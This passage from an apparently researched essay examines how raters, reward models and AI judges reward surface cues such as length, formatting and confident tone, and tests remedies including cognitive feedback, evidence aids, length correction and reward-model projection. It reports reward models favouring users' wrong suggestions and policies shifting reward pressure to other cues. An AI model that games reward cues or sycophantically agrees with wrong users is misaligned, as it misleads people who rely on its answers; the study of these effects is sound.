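In the same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, quoted in the programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised a score of 1417 on Arena for an "experimental chat version". That score ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But the model Meta released to the public was a different version.

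LMArena, which ran the site, said Meta should have made clear that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its rules, added the public version to the ranking, and published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that in these contests the model consistently gave longer and more formatted answers with frequent emoticons. AINews reports that the public version then ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

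This is good evidence that a developer can tune a model to win more votes, but weaker evidence about which features won them. Length had the largest weight in LMArena's regression that month and emojis had almost none, so the emojis may have won few votes despite being the most conspicuous part of the style. Meta hasn't described the tuning in enough detail to show whether it trained the model on ratings. The published contests record votes but not whether the answers were correct, so the experimental version may have been as accurate as the public one, or more accurate.

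*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a controlled experiment that measured accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned copies of a language model in the same way and with the same amount of data, but varied how much of the data came from Arena contests. The rest covered following instructions, mathematics, code and other languages. More Arena data consistently improved the model's score on an Arena-style test, but did not comparably improve its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

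The researchers take this as a sign that higher leaderboard positions may reflect a fit to Arena rather than general progress. Their result doesn't show that the model learned to disguise errors. Arena data contains the kinds of questions Arena users ask, so part of the gain may come from practice on similar prompts. Chat conversations are also unlikely to teach a model many new facts for a multiple-choice test. A stronger experiment would check the answers to the Arena-style questions and count how many of the extra wins went to wrong answers.

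## What reduces the influence of misleading cues?

Developers can try to help raters judge better, correct the ratings statistically, change the reward model or its training data, or use an AI judge instead of human raters. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, but few of the tests checked whether the preferred answers were correct.

### Showing raters their own weights

People often can't report which cues sway them, but a developer could estimate each cue's influence with a regression and show raters the results. Psychologists call such information *cognitive feedback*. *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information* (Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues, 1992) divides it into information about the task (how valid each cue is), the judge (how much weight that person gave each cue) and the match between them. For example, a rater of AI answers might learn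 that a firm tone had a validity of 0.1 in a checked batch, that they gave it a weight of 0.6, and that their scores correlated with correctness at only 0.21.

In one study, 133 students predicted how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, they received different combinations of feedback, or none, and repeated the task. Students who were shown how well each cue predicted wins did better than those who got no feedback. Students who were shown only how much weight they had given each cue did not, and adding this information to the first kind brought no further gain. A follow-up, *Effects of cognitive feedback components* (1994), again found that people needed the information about the task, and that how it was displayed mattered little.

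It may still be worth showing raters their own cue weights alongside the cue validities. In *To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005), people estimated the incomes of survey respondents. Seeing only their own weights had little effect, but people who saw both their weights and the task information improved the most.

Karelaia and Hogarth found the same main pattern across many studies. The product of G and Rs, which reflects how well judges weight the cues and how consistently they apply those weights, rose by an average of 0.35 when judges received task information and 0.28 when they received no feedback. The gap is small, but the benefit of task information remained after the researchers adjusted for the groups' different starting levels.

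Feedback can also do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a meta-analysis of 607 effects from many kinds of feedback, reports an average improvement of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

Nobody appears to have tried giving cognitive feedback to raters of AI answers. A developer would first have to check a sample of answers to measure how well each cue predicts quality, then repeat this for each new model because the cues' validity differs between models.

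### Instructions, separate questions and more time

Telling raters to ignore length or tone would be easier than training them through practice. The best comparison of the two approaches comes from research far removed from AI evaluation. *Men's perceptions of women's sexual interest* describes earlier experiments that tried to make men rely more on a woman's emotional expression and less on her attractiveness. Instructions increased the use of expression by 0.37 standard deviations, while feedback after each judgment increased it by 1.72. Instructions reduced the use of attractiveness by 0.33 standard deviations, and feedback reduced it by 0.65.

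Telling raters the outcome of each judgment is less promising for AI answers. According to Karelaia and Hogarth, this feedback helps in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but not in complex and uncertain ones. Instructions have had mixed results with text. Raters in Sap's experiment found tweets less offensive when the instructions pointed out the dialect, but Hosking's raters reported extra factual errors in off-topic answers even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request.

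Hosking's result is also a reason for caution about asking a separate question for each quality, since a general impression can influence every answer on the form. In *Play Favorites* (2025), three specially trained annotators scored each answer on every dimension. Their labels matched those of more experienced annotators 91% of the time on average, and at least 84% on each dimension. But the labels were highly skewed, so an annotator could often match by giving the most common one, and the study had no untrained group for comparison.

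Results from AI judges are mixed too. In *DEER* (2025), a judge scored 800 research reports on five dimensions, and the average score had little association with length, both overall and within most of the 50 tasks. In *REPA* (2025), however, judges of Russian text tended to choose the longer answer more often when asked about a specific type of error than when asked for an overall verdict. Asking separate questions therefore doesn't guarantee that length will have less influence.

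No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned human raters to get more time, or separate questions, and measured the effect on both how much they relied on each cue and how accurate they were. Extra time should help most when raters have something to check an answer against.

### Sources and AI assistants

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what raters should be given to check claims against. Crowdworkers judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the team compared their judgments with high-quality human labels. An AI assistant had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and produced a verdict with a confidence level. Different groups of raters saw different parts of this output.

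The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. The AI's verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time, compared with about 69% for unaided raters. Of the nine kinds of help, only search results with quoted evidence improved raters' overall accuracy, raising it to about 73%. The evidence raised accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

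When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the effect was larger in both directions. They were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did about as well as unaided raters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger as "spoon-feeding", where a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

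Jain and colleagues also had the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and used the majority verdict of human raters for the other 280. This combination was right on 89.3% of all 1,918 sentences when the raters were unaided and 91.3% when they saw evidence. The AI alone was right on 87.7%.

Practice may explain part of the improvement in accuracy when raters saw evidence, because the aided ratings came later, from a pool of people who had already done similar tasks. In a still later round, the AI and unaided raters together reached 90.3% accuracy. By then, evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, reduced it. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether these aids still improve accuracy.

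Critiques written by AI have similar limits. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out flaws in answers, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone. They also report that debates between AIs help a judge only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

These experiments measured how accurate raters were, not how much each cue influenced them. The raters judged single sentences, which are short and have no headings, so we can't tell whether seeing evidence would also stop raters from rewarding a full answer for its layout.

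### Predicting the vote at equal length

If raters' preferences can't be changed, an analyst can try to subtract them afterwards. Arena's style control does this for human votes, and length-controlled AlpacaEval does it for an AI judge. In AlpacaEval, a judge such as GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the corrected version fits a logistic regression to these verdicts using the model, the prompt and the difference in length. In simplified form:

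P(judge prefers the model) = sigmoid(model's advantage + effect of length difference + effect of prompt)

The analyst then sets the length difference to zero and averages the predictions over the prompts. Suppose a model's advantage adds 0.2 to the log-odds that the judge prefers its answer, its longer answer adds 0.6, and the prompt adds nothing. The judge should prefer its answer 69% of the time, but only 55% if both answers were the same length.

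*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports that correcting for length raised the rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Proprietary models generally moved up because their answers were often shorter. The improvement suggests that the AI judge had favoured length more than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is more accurate, because Arena's voters also favour long answers.

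*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares the correction with human choices more directly. GPT-4 answered the same questions with instructions to be concise, be detailed or improve quality. People and an AI judge compared these answers with the usual AlpacaEval reference answers. People also compared them with references of similar length, which is close to the situation the correction is meant to predict.

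| GPT-4's instruction | People, usual reference | AI judge, usual reference | AI judge, corrected for length | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Improved quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

The AI judge's raw verdicts were within about five points of people's choices, and the correction moved all three win rates further from those choices. This is partly because the correction removes more than the effect of padding. People preferred ordinary answers to the concise ones, probably in part because the concise ones contained less, and the correction removes that disadvantage too.

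Even when people judged answers of similar length, the corrected scores were about six points too high for the concise answers and almost ten points too low for the improved ones. The correction apparently treated some of the improvement in quality as an effect of length. The references also changed between the two comparisons, so length may not explain the whole difference.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression also needs both short and long answers from each model. If a model's answers are always twice as long as the baseline's, the prediction at equal length is an extrapolation, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Prompting the model for some shorter answers would supply the missing data.

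### Taking length out of a reward model

Correcting a leaderboard leaves the reward model unchanged. Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representation of each answer. They took the average representation of verbose correct answers, subtracted the average for concise correct answers, and treated the result as a direction that stands for length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the representation of a new answer, the corrected representation is

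h − (p · h) p

The reward model then scores the answer without the component that lies along p. This needs no retraining.

The team tested the method on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a verbose version of the correct answer of about 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, before and after the correction.

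| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older model favoured verbose answers, while the four newer ones penalised them. AllenAI-Llama-8B, for example, was right 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise but only 56% when it was verbose. The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

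The correction recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of the newer models, but the gain in Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be reliable. It also closed the gap in DeBERTa, but only by reducing its accuracy on verbose answers to about chance. Length had been that model's only means of identifying correct answers to these problems.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to each new mathematics problem, their choices were right 62.8% of the time after correction, compared with 62.1% before. The benefit in ordinary use may therefore be much smaller than the table suggests, since few real answers differ in length as much as those used for the table.

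The same method worked well for hedging, but not for agreement with the user. A hedge in the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 9 to 31 points before the correction and by less than 2 afterwards. When the prompt included a user's wrong suggestion, the models favoured the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of the questions they could otherwise answer. Reducing this tendency also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

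### When the pressure moves to another cue

A policy that can no longer earn reward from length may earn it from something else, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning and subtracted a per-token penalty from the reward. The table compares training without the penalty to training with the largest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

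| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage.

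Hedges add words and lower reward model scores, so under a length penalty, omitting them raises the policy's reward in two ways. The fall in accuracy may have a separate cause. A shorter answer leaves less room to work through a question, which could lead to more mistakes even if the model's confidence stayed the same.

Reducing a reward model's weight on one cue can also change how much training increases another, depending on how the two cues correlate in the policy's answers. Suppose that a reward model gives length and firm tone a weight of 0.6 each, and that long answers tend to hedge, so the two cues correlate at −0.5. If the cues follow bell curves, training at β = 1 moves each cue by its own weight plus the correlation times the other cue's weight. Firmness of tone therefore rises by 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 standard deviations. If the developer sets the weight on length to zero, firmness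 rises by 0.6, twice as much. If the cues were uncorrelated, firmness would rise by 0.6 with or without this change.

The same correction can therefore have different side effects in different policies. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from one that moves the bias or removes too much, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. Developers have to train or select with the corrected reward and check the resulting outputs.

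A published method that adjusts rewards for length reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within each prompt, all four newer reward models penalised length on AlpacaEval questions after the adjustment. In three of them, the correlation was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, the accuracy of the answers chosen by one reward model fell by 3.6 points.

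Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works, and none included enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than shifted to another cue. Twelve showed that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not include measurements of a stated set of other cues. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, which can be linked in unexpected ways. Across 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour sycophantic replies. In the training experiment, though, sycophancy did not change reliably.

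### Changing what the data teaches

A developer can also act before fitting the reward, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed Arena's votes on refusals. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop a slight preference from growing over repeated rounds of training. The method uses GPT-4o to guess which features, such as clarity or conciseness, decided each human choice. A classifier then assigns features to new prompts. The method adjusts these assignments to keep each feature as common as it is in the human data, then instructs the model to write accordingly.

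After four rounds of training, a 7-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 1,187 characters, compared with 1,709 for a standard method and 1,689 for the same method with a length penalty. The length-controlled win rate was also higher, at 15.2% compared with 13.1%. But preserving raters' preferences may not explain the shorter answers, because answers averaged 1,211 characters even when the team assigned features at random, though the win rate fell to 11.6%. The method also preserves raters' mistakes. If they often chose answers for their confident tone, it will keep specifying a confident tone just as often.

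In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for unwanted behavior that a model could learn from preference data before training begins. They use a sparse autoencoder, as Movva's team did, to find features that differ between chosen and rejected answers, then predict how training will change the model. On Dolci, a public preference dataset, these predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much different features changed, and predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The analysis showed that some of the data rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model's safety score did fall after training.

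The team then tried to stop the model learning Dolci's heavy formatting. Leaving the formatting tokens out of training and subtracting a formatting score from the reward worked best, and both mostly preserved accuracy. Results depended on the classifier that detected the formatting. Filtering individual tokens was less reliable in a separate test with planted traits, including overconfidence. This is probably because overconfidence is spread through a whole answer, while bold text is easy to locate. Developers can use such tools to see which traits the data rewards, but a person still has to decide which of those traits are mistakes.

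### Replacing raters with AI judges

AI judges don't get tired, and developers can run them on far more answers than people could read. But if one judge labels all the data, its biases affect every label.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured these biases in five models from 2024 and 2025. In one set of 50 pairs, each pair contained an answer and a version padded to nearly three times its length. In another set, each pair had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. The table shows the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

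| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three judges clearly preferred longer answers. Claude's slight preference for shorter ones amounts to six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. All five judges usually chose the complete answer over one that had been cut off, so even those that favoured padding could detect missing content.

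Changing the judge can thus change which cues the data rewards, and replacing people with AI judges may strengthen the influence of those cues. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) reports that on one dataset, AI judges' scores rose more steeply with length than people's scores did.

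Better instructions can help AI judges. Soumik asked them to score five criteria and reason step by step, then repeated the comparison with the answers in the opposite order and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached 71%. Gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to be reliable. Some of the improvement may come from recording more ties. Higher agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because the human raters themselves respond to layout.

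### What if the cue is partly valid?

Every remedy that deletes a cue also discards any information the cue carries about quality. In the earlier two-cue example, a reward model gave evidence a weight of 0.3 and tone a weight of 0.6. Suppose length replaces tone, with the same weight. If length has a validity of 0.1, ignoring it raises the correlation between the reward model's scores and correctness from 0.31 to 0.50. If length has a validity of 0.4, ignoring it lowers the correlation from 0.58 to 0.50, whereas the ideal weights would raise it to 0.64.

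Removing length as a cue improves accuracy here only if its validity is below about 0.31, even though the reward model gives length too much weight in both cases. A developer who knows only that raters overuse a cue therefore can't tell whether removing it will help. It is better to reduce the cue's weight to match its validity, which requires checking some answers against the truth.

How well a cue predicts the right answer can also change from one set of answers to the next. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines AI judges that compare answers about images and tend to favour the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. A judge that ignored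 the image and always picked the more informative answer would have scored 68% and 50% on the two sets.
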